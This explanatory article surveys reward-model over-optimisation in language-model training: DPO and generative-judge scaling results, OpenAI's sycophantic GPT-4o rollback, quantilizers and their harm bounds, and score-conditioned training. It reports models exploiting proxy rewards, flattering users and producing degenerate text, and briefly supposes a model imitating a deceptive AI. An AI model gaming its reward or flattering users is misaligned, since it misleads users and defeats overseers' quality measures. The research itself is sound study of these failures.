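Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution to solve for the reward. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the comparisons.

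Over-optimisation still occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset, and its preferences replaced the gold reward. With weaker penalties, the share of wins rose and then fell. Many of the runs that moved furthest from the reference policy performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

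Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls, but they do not show which of the two formulas is right.

The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. In direct methods such as IPO, the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy has a better reward model. Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation in the earlier experiments, so this result need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered.

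One of the paper's examples shows how such a policy can go wrong without a separate scorer to exploit. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of answers 1 and 2, with each winning once. The loss is lowest when the policy gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability. A policy that gives each a probability of one half does this, but so does one that always gives answer 3, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so training can shift probability to unseen answers without raising the loss.

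### When the judge is itself a language model

Some newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing, where no program can check the result. Throughout training, a policy wrote new pairs of stories, a judge of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters picked the better story in each pair, and DPO updated the policy. The gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories, rated the policies in Elo points, which are computed from pairwise comparisons.

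These judges' accuracy on ordinary text was a poor guide to how much optimisation they could withstand. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on stories written by people, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. One rose to 803 points but finished training at 501, while a policy trained by the same judge model before it had learned to judge stories finished at 542.

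Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the main record ended at about step 460. Under a judge that answered without reasoning first, larger policies reached higher ratings. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a stronger policy may find a weak judge's mistakes sooner, but they did not test this.

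In the same experiments, too strong a penalty also lowered quality. Of five penalty strengths, the weakest led to the highest gold rating, 1,122 points, compared with 357 for the strongest in the same set of records. The best of these policies had moved only about 0.9 nats by the researchers' smoothed records, so these runs probably ended before the point where harder optimisation reduces quality.

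The gold ratings should be treated with some caution. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94% of the stories began with the same line, a fault that the gold model evidently did not penalise much. When the researchers used a different, larger language model to compare stories from the two kinds of judge, it chose those from judges that answered at once in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference.

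### Mathematics, where answers can be checked

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked directly, so measuring their quality doesn't require a gold model. In an informal experiment on competition problems, a classifier learned to distinguish a weak language model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, then selected the solution it scored highest out of n for each new problem. As n increased, the share of correct answers often rose at first and then fell.

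A second version of the experiment subtracted a small multiple of a stronger classifier's score from the weak classifier's score, so that among solutions the weak classifier rated about equally, the worse one tended to be chosen. The share of correct answers dropped sharply, but the weak classifier's scores for the chosen solutions hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have missed the drop.

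Yano and colleagues looked for such declines on a much larger scale, across 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. In some settings, accuracy kept rising but fell further and further behind that of a perfect selector given the same draws. In others, it levelled off or declined. A test with few draws can mislead, because extreme scores decide the outcome only after many draws, whereas a second draw helps whenever a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Accuracy may therefore rise and then fall, or fall and then recover.

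The threshold also depends on how hard the question is. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers problems on which a model passes an automatic check only after many attempts. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing answer is wrong equals

(1 − α) × ε / ρ

where α is here the share of answers that are right, ε the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ the share of all answers that pass. Suppose that 1% of wrong answers pass and no right answer fails. If one answer in eight passes, about 7% of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in 64 passes, the figure is 64%. Human experts who rechecked a sample of passing answers found the same tendency: the more attempts a problem had needed, the more often the answer was wrong. Language models acting as judges underestimated these errors. A fixed number of draws can therefore be harmless on easy questions and mostly select errors on hard ones.

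### The GPT-4o rollback

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 is probably the best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company published a longer account within days.

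That account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

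OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

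Lambert presents the episode as a case of over-optimisation and suspects that reinforcement learning increased whichever reward was easiest to raise. The broad pattern fits, because the measures that OpenAI was optimising and monitoring looked good while the model got worse. But OpenAI had changed the proxy, whereas Gao and colleagues kept it fixed and varied only the strength of optimisation. OpenAI's explanation is also more about the balance between reward signals than the amount of training.

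The trial with users could not have exposed the fault reliably either, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. Less optimisation against the same mixture of rewards would probably have produced less flattery. OpenAI has not published quality scores from different stages of the training run, so it is unknown whether stopping earlier would have given users a better model than the one they had.

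## What is gained by sampling from the top fraction instead of taking the top text?

Developers rarely know in advance where quality will start to fall, so a rule that limits the damage wherever the fall begins would be useful. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one called the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of what the reference policy would produce, ranked by proxy reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, shows that Taylor was thinking more about powerful AI agents than about text. Its example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

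### The rule

The top fraction is a fraction of the reference policy's probability. Suppose the policy gives one of four answers to a question:

| Answer | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 3 | 15% | 75% | 50% |
| D | 4 | 5% | 25% | 50% |

At q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference policy. At q = 0.2, answers C and D exactly fill the top fifth, so each becomes five times as likely as under the reference policy. At q = 0.1, D takes up half of the top tenth and C fills the rest. At q = 0.05 or below, the quantilizer always returns D.

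Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property on which the theory depends. If Q(y) is the probability that the quantilizer returns text y, then

Q(y) ≤ π₀(y) / q

In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether a clever system could fill the top fraction with trivial variations of one dangerous option. Splitting an option into variants doesn't make it more likely to be sampled, because the variants share the probability the reference policy gives that option.

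Nobody can list every possible text, but the same discussion describes two ways to approximate the rule. A developer can draw many texts to estimate the score that only a fraction q of them exceed, then draw new texts until one exceeds that score, which takes 1/q draws on average. Or the developer can draw n texts and return one at random from the k highest-scoring, where k/n = q.

The random choice matters because a rule that accepted any text above a threshold would also accept the most extreme one. Taylor (2016) describes a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would meet the requirement. A quantilizer would choose such a plan at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy would.

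### The guarantee

Let c(y) be some cost of text y that the reward model does not register, such as harm to a reader. The cost may be zero or positive but never negative. Since no text becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

average cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × average cost under the reference policy

The proof requires that no cost be negative, because the inequality replaces each probability with its upper limit, which could lower the total if some costs were negative. The developer does not need to know what the cost is or which texts carry it.

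The bound also holds exactly for the method that takes n draws and returns one of the best k at random. Each draw is text y with probability π₀(y), and the method then returns that draw with probability at most 1/k. Over n draws, the probability of returning y is therefore at most (n/k) × π₀(y), which equals π₀(y)/q because q = k/n.

Suppose the reference policy recommends a dangerous combination of drugs in one answer in a million, and the reward model does not penalise it. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer gives that advice at most once in a thousand answers, whereas a rule that always returned the highest-scoring text might give it every time. The quantilizer reaches its limit only if all the dangerous answers score in the top thousandth. If the danger is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in a million.

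One dangerous answer in a thousand can still be far too many. A service that gives a million answers a day would go from about one dangerous answer a day to as many as 1,000.

The bound is nearly useless against common faults. If the reference policy flatters the user in 5% of its answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could flatter the user in every answer without breaking the bound. The bound therefore protects much better against rare disasters than against the padding and flattery that reward models often encourage.

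### Why no other rule scores higher within the bound

Suppose a developer wants the average harm to be at most 1/q times its level under the original model π₀, whichever texts turn out to be harmful. A rule that gives some text y a probability above π₀(y)/q would break this bound if all the harm came from y, so an acceptable rule must keep every text within that limit. The quantilizer is the rule that gets the highest average score within these limits. It gives the top-scoring text as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for the next one, until the probabilities add up to 1.

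This argument assumes that the developer knows nothing about the cost except its average under the reference policy. Carey examined what happens under other assumptions, treating the cost as the gap between proxy and true reward. If the reward model overrates the reference policy's texts by k points on average and never underrates any text, then

average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.01, the true reward falls short of the proxy by at most 1 point if the reward model never underrates texts. Real reward models err in both directions, and if the model can underrate texts by up to half a point, the maximum shortfall rises to 50.5 points. This is because underrated texts can cancel out overrated ones in the average, so a small average error may hide large ones. A developer can restore the simpler formula by averaging only the overestimates and counting every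 underestimate as zero, though a modest sample of texts may miss the rare, large overestimates that matter most.

If the errors have no limit in either direction, only copying the reference policy has a guarantee. In his forum post *When to use quantilization*, also from 2019, Carey adds that quantilizing is worthwhile only if the score rises quickly enough as q falls to outweigh the growing term k/q. When most texts score about the same, copying the reference policy is safer.

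### The same bound for best-of-n

Best-of-n is the sampling method above with k = 1, so it makes no text more than n times as likely. The weight it gives to a text at position u in the ranking, n × uⁿ⁻¹, is also at most n because u is at most 1.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives this limit differently, by bounding the Rényi divergence of best-of-n. Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order. At order 1, it equals the KL divergence. As the order grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any text becomes more likely, and the bound for best-of-n approaches log n.

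The guarantee therefore applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, but the two methods choose different texts. In the table below, a text's percentile is its position in the reference policy's ranking, with 1 at the top.

| | Quantilizer, q = 1/100 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how much likelier any text becomes | 100 times | 100 times |
| Average percentile | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| KL divergence | 4.61 nats | 3.62 nats |
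| Chance of a text from the top 1% | 100% | 63% |
| Chance of a text from the top 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |

The quantilizer's KL divergence is log 100, because every text it can return has become 100 times as likely. Best-of-100 has a lower divergence because 37% of its texts come from below the top 1%. It returns the very highest-scoring texts about as often as the quantilizer, so when the two methods have the same bound, best-of-100 is, if anything, the milder one.

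Which method scores higher also depends on what the developer wants to limit. Best-of-n scores higher for a fixed KL divergence, while a quantilizer scores higher for a fixed limit on how many times more likely any text can become. For example, a quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-100, 3.62 nats, has q = 0.027 and an average percentile of 0.987, compared with 0.990 for best-of-100, but it makes no text more than 37 times as likely.

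Best-of-n keeps every possible cost within n times its original level, as quantilizing does, but its average score is slightly lower. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* was therefore wrong to write that only quantilizing can guarantee this bound.

When the number of draws is already fixed, sampling from the top fraction greatly lowers the worst-case rate of harm. With 10,000 draws, taking the top text could raise the rate of a one-in-a-million harm to 1%, while picking at random from the best 100 keeps it to at most 0.01%. A developer who can choose the number of draws could instead draw only 100 texts and return the best, which gives the same bound and nearly the same average percentile with a hundredth of the computation. For that developer, sampling from the top fraction adds little beyond a slightly higher score.

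### Language models as reference policies

Taylor's survey identifies the choice of reference distribution as the main problem with quantilizers. Random draws from it must be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. MIRI's announcement suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. Quantilizers are more practical for text than LessWrong's reference entry, *Quantilization*, suggests. It still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a language model trained on human writing can supply the draws, and a reward model can rank them.

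In the 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn suggested prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish a task, then drawing several answers and returning the best.

With a single draw, the system is about as safe as the person it imitates, and no more capable. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, since both outcomes are rare under the reference distribution. Prompting for an extremely capable person improves the answers but raises the risk. An imitated biologist might invent something beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. More draws reach rarer texts, and in Jermyn's worst case the model plays a deceptive AI posing as a capable and good biologist.

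A quantilizer can make an output at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so lowering q raises the limit for useful and harmful outputs alike. If the reference policy finds a solution once in 100,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 finds it at most once in 100, and the same limit applies to an equally rare harm. The trade is favourable only when the score selects for solutions much more strongly than for harms.

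Stricter selection also soon takes a lot of compute, as it does with best-of-n. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to the usefulness of language models and that a developer would probably do better to train a larger model for longer.

One commenter objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search directly for the highest score, and need not be safer than the language model itself. The commenter thought that training a second model on the selected texts might avoid the extra computation of repeated draws, and was more concerned that the reference distribution itself may not be safe.

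Current language models carry that danger because they learn from fiction as well as from records of what people do, so their estimates of which actions are likely can be skewed. Chat models have usually also been through reinforcement learning, and any flattery they learned there is already part of the reference policy the quantilizer samples from. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested using a base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, but expected it to perform too poorly to be practical.

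### Tests on small control tasks

In an early experiment with quantilizers, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, placed a simulated agent on a grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. Another tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Standard reinforcement learning agents could not overcome the false reward, while quantilizing helped. The benefit grows with the number of goal tiles, since a random choice among the false tile and one goal tile is right only half the time, but with four goal tiles it is right four times in five.

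Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks with human demonstrations: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each task had a flawed proxy. The hopping robot's proxy was how far it leaned forward, and the agent trained to maximise this proxy leaned forward and fell over. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

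The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximising agents on all three tasks. At hopping, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations and ignored the proxy, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than this network. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilizing outperformed the baselines on these tasks is too strong, given the comparison with imitation.

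These results support quantilizing over unlimited maximising, but a developer can also avoid the harm of a bad proxy by not using it at all. A quantilizer is therefore only worth using if it also beats the unoptimised reference policy.

### Leaving out the very top

A quantilizer can still return the highest-scoring text. Alex Altair asked in a 2023 forum question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, why a quantilizer shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

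Always taking one fixed text removes the guarantee. That text's probability rises to 1, however rarely the reference policy writes it, and any hidden harm it causes comes with every answer. Sampling from a band keeps a weaker guarantee. The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile contains 9% of the reference policy's probability, so each text in it becomes about 11 times as likely, compared with 10 times for the whole top tenth. The average percentile also falls, from 95 to 94.5, so the band is worse on both measures for a developer who knows nothing about where the errors lie.

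Leaving out the top 1% raises average quality only if those texts are worse, on average, than the rest of the top tenth. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed and independent of quality, leaving them out lowers average quality. When quality and noise vary equally, texts from the top tenth are on average about 1.24 standard deviations better than a typical text, and about 1.17 without the top 1%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports inflated winning scores for models that control robots, but inflation alone doesn't show that leaving out the top 1% would help, because the winner's curse inflates winning scores even when the top candidate is the best choice.

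Sampling at random from the top tenth of texts by reward gives most of the protection against bad top texts, unless those texts are very harmful. Suppose texts in the top 1% are worthless and those in the band, meaning the rest of the top tenth, are worth 1 point each. Always taking the top text yields 0 points, sampling from the whole top tenth yields 0.9 on average, and sampling from the band yields 1. If each text in the top 1% instead does 20 points of harm, sampling from the whole top tenth averages −1.1 and sampling from the band still yields 1, so excluding the top 1% matters much more.

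Khalaf and colleagues tested a proxy that disagreed with the true reward only among the top 5% of 60,000 answers. They spread the choice over high-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one, and tuned how widely to spread it. From roughly 50 draws onwards, this raised the expected true reward by about 10% over best-of-n. The highest-scoring answers could still be chosen.

In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, one person proposed sampling from a band between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Another raised the main objection to a band, which is that in most cases it would contain bad actions too. Gui and colleagues' results on short programs give this objection some support, because the entire top-scoring eighth of answers did worse than average. A cut at the 99th percentile might have left much of that problem in place.

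Jeremy Gillen's 2023 post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* shows when theory favours leaving out the highest-scoring options. If the developer knows only the average size of the reward model's errors on ordinary options, the best rule is always the ordinary quantilizer, which keeps the highest-scoring options. Gillen then assumed a reward model that gives a range of likely values for each option, along with a bound on how badly those ranges fit the truth on average. In some of his simulated examples, the best rule left out the highest-scoring options because their estimates were too noisy. Their high scores mattered only because they coincided with greater uncertainty. With a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, a developer could exclude texts with unreliable scores, whether high or low, and keep the top-scoring texts whose scores are reliable.

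According to one answer to Altair's question, a developer who knows the exact distributions of true quality and heavy-tailed noise can calculate the best percentile and always choose it instead of randomising, but small errors in those distributions can change the result a lot. The distributions would be hard to learn accurately enough, because the result depends on the rarest texts.

### Many choices in a row

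The guarantee covers a single choice from the reference distribution, and it can weaken sharply when a system makes many. Suppose one in ten of the reference policy's replies flatters the user, flattering replies always score highest, and a developer applies a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to every reply. Each reply's expected harm is still at most 10 times what it would be under the reference policy, but every reply is now flattering. Suppose also that one flattering reply does no harm but ten in a row mislead the user badly. If the reference policy's replies are independent, it causes that harm in about one in ten billion ten-reply conversations, while the quantilizer causes it in all of them.

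If the harms were independent and added up, the expected total would still be at most ten times the original. That bound can fail when harm depends on a combination of choices. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a 2018 post, Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions in sequence. She gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy, but the hidden penalty in her model accumulates step by step, so it does not cover this kind of harm.

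Quantilizing whole sequences restores the bound. If the developer could draw complete conversations and pick at random from the top tenth, ten flattering replies in a row would become at most ten times as likely, or one in a billion. Gillen suggests generating such a sequence one step at a time, with each step's probabilities adjusted for the earlier steps. For a single answer, the developer can score finished texts instead of choosing sentence by sentence. This is harder for a conversation, because the later replies depend on what the user writes.

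## Can a model be trained to aim for a good score instead of the best one?

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about 100 draws for every answer. Developers could reduce this to one draw by training the language model itself to write texts with good scores. They can teach the model what texts with different scores look like and then ask for a particular score, or they can keep reinforcement learning but limit what a policy gains from very high scores.

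### Asking for a score

Asking for a score, or conditioning on it, takes three steps:

1. People or a reward model rate a large collection of texts.
2. Developers put each rating in front of its text and train the language model to predict the next token, as in ordinary training.
3. When a user asks a question, the system puts the wanted rating in front of it, and the model continues from there.

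The idea resembles the decision transformer, a model that learns to play games by predicting sequences of positions, moves and scores.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If their proxy rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly always returns C when the developer asks for a score of 3. When asked for 3 or more, it returns C 75% of the time and D 25% of the time, just like the quantilizer with q = 0.2. In general, if a share p of answers have the requested score, each of them becomes 1/p times as likely, so the quantilizer's bound applies with p in place of q.

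Real models learn these frequencies only approximately, and least well for rare scores. If the developer asks for a score of 10, which no text in the data earned, the data do not determine what the model will write.

The main argument for conditioning is that a developer can ask for a high score that people still regularly reach. Texts with such scores should exploit the raters' biases less than the highest-scoring text does. Conditioning may also preserve variety, because the model learns to reproduce the whole range of texts with a given rating. That helps a user who wants several drafts to choose from.

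Models trained this way tend to perform worse, because predicting what texts of every quality look like is harder than producing good ones. They also still exploit the raters to some extent, and do so more as the requested score rises, because the texts that exploit raters are concentrated among the highest-scoring ones, whichever method finds them. A variety of typical behaviour is also less useful in a system that acts in the world than in one that writes text.

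### Is reinforcement learning so different?

Reinforcement learning does not usually find the highest possible score. PPO is not guaranteed to reach it, and developers check samples to see whether a policy is just exploiting the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, kept their final policies far short of the point where the summaries became nonsensical. But the argument for conditioning requires only that reinforcement learning keeps pushing the score up until something stops it, whereas a conditioned model has a target from the start.

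The claim about variety is more doubtful. OpenAI trained one of its models, text-davinci-002, to imitate highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. Its answers still varied so little that observers at first blamed reinforcement learning. When asked for a random number, the model strongly favoured 97. Developers can also adjust how varied either kind of model's answers are during sampling, for example with top-p sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens. But top-p sampling doesn't use the reward, so it is a quantilizer only in a loose sense.

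One possible reply is that training a model on its own highly rated outputs may amount to a step of reinforcement learning. Another is that OpenAI may have trained text-davinci-002 for too long. More importantly, the model imitated good texts without learning to distinguish them from bad ones, so it was not conditioned on a score.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compares these two kinds of training directly. The researchers repeatedly sampled texts from GPT-2, scored them and sorted them into five equal groups by reward. They gave each group its own reward token and trained the model to predict each text from its group's token, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. In the next round, they prompted the model with the top group's token and added the new texts to the data.

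The reward was the score from Perspective, a Google service that detects toxic comments. Unmodified GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of the test prompts. After PPO with a KL penalty, the figure was 4.4%, and after Quark it was 3.5%. On story prompts, which neither model was trained on, the figures were 4.8% for PPO and 1.8% for Quark. People who compared the two models' texts on the first set of prompts judged PPO's less toxic in 12% of comparisons and Quark's less toxic in another 12%. They judged Quark's text more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO's in 18%.

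Lu and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text. This ratio was 0.79 when they trained on all five groups and 0.43 when they trained on the top group alone. Training on the top group alone also lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 3.5% to 1.4%, but made the text much less fluent. Imitating only the best texts can thus reduce variety that conditioning preserves. But PPO and conditioning both scored 0.80 for variety in the main test, so these results do not favour conditioning over KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

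Quark is also not a form of lower-reward sampling in practice, because it always conditions generation on the top reward group. When the researchers used randomly chosen groups to collect new texts instead, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation roughly tripled to 10.9%, still far below the figure for unmodified GPT-2.

### Raising the request over time

A model trained only on human examples cannot be expected to do much better than the best of them. To get past this limit, Sam Marks suggests in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that developers feed a conditioned model's own outputs back into its training data. He describes three ways of choosing the score to request:

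- Ask for a fixed score that would be good enough.
- Ask for a fixed percentile of the scores seen so far, such as the 95th, so that the target rises as the model improves.
- Pick the score at random, with a weight that grows exponentially with the score. This produces the tilted distribution.

Marks prefers the percentile and calls it an implementation of a quantilizer. But the quantilizer's bound on how much more likely an output can become applies to each round separately, and the increases multiply. Suppose the highest-scoring text is a harmful one that people write once in a million times, the model learns perfectly, and in each round it is asked for the top 5% of the previous round's outputs. The harmful text can become 20 times as likely in every round, making up 0.8% of answers after three rounds, 16% after four and 100% after five.

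One safeguard Marks mentions is keeping a fixed share of human examples in the data, such as half. In this example, that delays the takeover by only one round. Training on everything collected so far would slow it further. Asking for a fixed score avoids the problem, because adding more texts with that score does not change their relative frequencies. For the same reason, this method does not make the model better than a perfectly trained model was at the start.

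Marks hopes that undesirable behaviour would spread slowly and hesitantly enough for people to notice it and give it low ratings. He concedes that a model trained for long enough could come to treat reward hacking as normal, and that harmful and desirable behaviour may differ very little in the model's predictions. People would also have little time to react in the example, where harmful text grows from 0.2% to 21% of answers in two rounds even when half of the data comes from people.

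### Labels from the start

Developers can also add the ratings earlier, while the model is first learning language. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on text in which a marker before each sentence showed whether its score was above a threshold. To generate text, they prompted the models with the marker for scores above the threshold. They had three separate aims: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and writing Python code in the standard style.

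Of the five training objectives that used ratings, conditioning gave the best overall balance between following the preferences and general ability. The conditioned models' text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The conditioned models also did about as well as ordinary ones after further training on language-understanding tasks. Adding the markers only for the last tenth of training worked less well than using them throughout.

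A two-way label is closer to aiming for a good score than Quark's top group is. A sentence that barely passes the threshold gets the same marker as a perfect one, so training doesn't push the model to score further above the threshold. Korbak and colleagues connect this to quantilizing and expect such models to exploit reward models less. But the quantilizer's bound weakens over a longer text, because the labels apply to single sentences. If half of all sentences counted as good at every point, a passage of ten good sentences could become 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely.

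Their experiments do not show whether the models exploited the scores less, because they measured success with the same scoring functions that supplied the labels. They also compared conditioning with ordinary fine-tuning rather than with reinforcement learning, which they expected to need less data to produce an assistant like ChatGPT.

### The missing measurement

A direct test would be to ask a conditioned model for a series of proxy scores, from low to high, and measure the true quality of the texts it writes for each. Gao and colleagues proposed this test in a footnote in 2022, with the gold reward as the measure of quality. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for language models.

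Quark comes closest, but it compared the groups only by the score used for training. Lu and colleagues asked the model for text from each of the five groups and found that toxicity, as measured by Perspective, fell steadily from the worst group to the best. This shows that the model followed the requests, but not that the better-scoring texts were better. The human raters saw only texts from the top group.

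If the gold reward peaked at a middling requested score, as it would in the earlier example of a reward model that overrates long answers, developers could ask for that score. If it kept rising with the requested score, asking for less would only lower quality. Marks suggested a related experiment that would repeat the Reddit summarisation project with a fixed reward model and compare how quickly over-optimisation appears under repeated conditioning and under reinforcement learning.

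### Training towards a target average

Reinforcement learning can also aim for a target score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to raise the score from each of several reward models only to the point where that model stops being useful. They call this threshold the proxy point, and it is measured in proxy reward rather than nats.

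The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. To find each reward's proxy point, they trained policies without a KL penalty and recorded the reward value at which the evaluation score began to fall. Because the two rewards interacted, the best pair of values differed from the proxy points found separately, and worked better as a target than those points did.

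The most successful version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each average reward at its target. During training, each reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when it is above it. The weight can become negative, so that further increases in that reward count against the policy. This version did slightly better than one that only required each reward to reach its target, and both did better than ordinary PPO. A third version maximised the rewards subject to a ceiling on each. It did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

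The targets had to be quite accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off lower, while setting them 10% too high let the policy pass the useful range and reduced quality. Finding the targets took ten training runs. A search that adjusted them during a single, longer run also worked, but it had to check true quality repeatedly. The evidence is also limited because the evaluation score averaged automatic measures of wording and variety, with no human judges.

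*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts this method to a single learned reward model, as a baseline for its own proposal. With only one reward, the policy that reaches a given average reward with the smallest KL divergence is a tilted distribution. Perfect training would therefore give the same result as an ordinary KL penalty of the right strength, except that the developer chooses a target score instead of β.

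An average target also doesn't stop the policy from writing the highest-scoring texts. In the four-answer example, the tilted distribution with an average reward of 3 returns D, the top-scoring answer, 38% of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 returns D only 25% of the time, even though its average reward is higher (3.25). If D earns its score by exploiting the reward model, the average target gives less protection than the quantilizer.

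Human examples can supply a target when no measure of true quality is available. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a policy to match the rewards of human demonstrations instead of maximising the reward. The method did about as well as carefully tuned baselines on two language tasks. But human examples can set the target too low. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model to human-written ones more than half the time, and a policy that only matched the human summaries' scores might have missed that improvement.

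### Capping the reward of each text

Capping each text's reward removes the incentive to prefer the very highest scores. If a developer counts every reward above 3 as 3 in the four-answer example, C and D get the same reward. Training with a KL penalty then keeps D a third as likely as C, as it was under the reference policy. As the penalty weakens, the probabilities of A and B approach zero, and the policy approaches the quantilizer with q = 0.2.

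In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb proposes a smooth version of this cap, because the sudden change at a hard threshold can cause problems in training. In the notation used here, the goal is a policy in which

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − c)/a))

where c is the cap and a sets how gradually it takes effect. For scores far below c, the probability of a text grows exponentially with its reward, as in the tilted distribution. Well above c, the extra factor is close to 1 and higher scores bring almost no advantage. As a shrinks to zero, the policy becomes a quantilizer. Kolb planned to reach it by adapting soft Q-learning, an existing reinforcement learning method, and to start with rewards capped in this way. In a long task the cap applies to the total reward, so the system must keep track of what it has already earned. A text that gets a single score at the end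 avoids this complication. Kolb's document is a project plan and contains no results.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested similar reward formulas on language models in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They argue that the training reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts a reference answer's score from the score of the policy's answer and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. The training reward is the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's answer, which cannot exceed 1.

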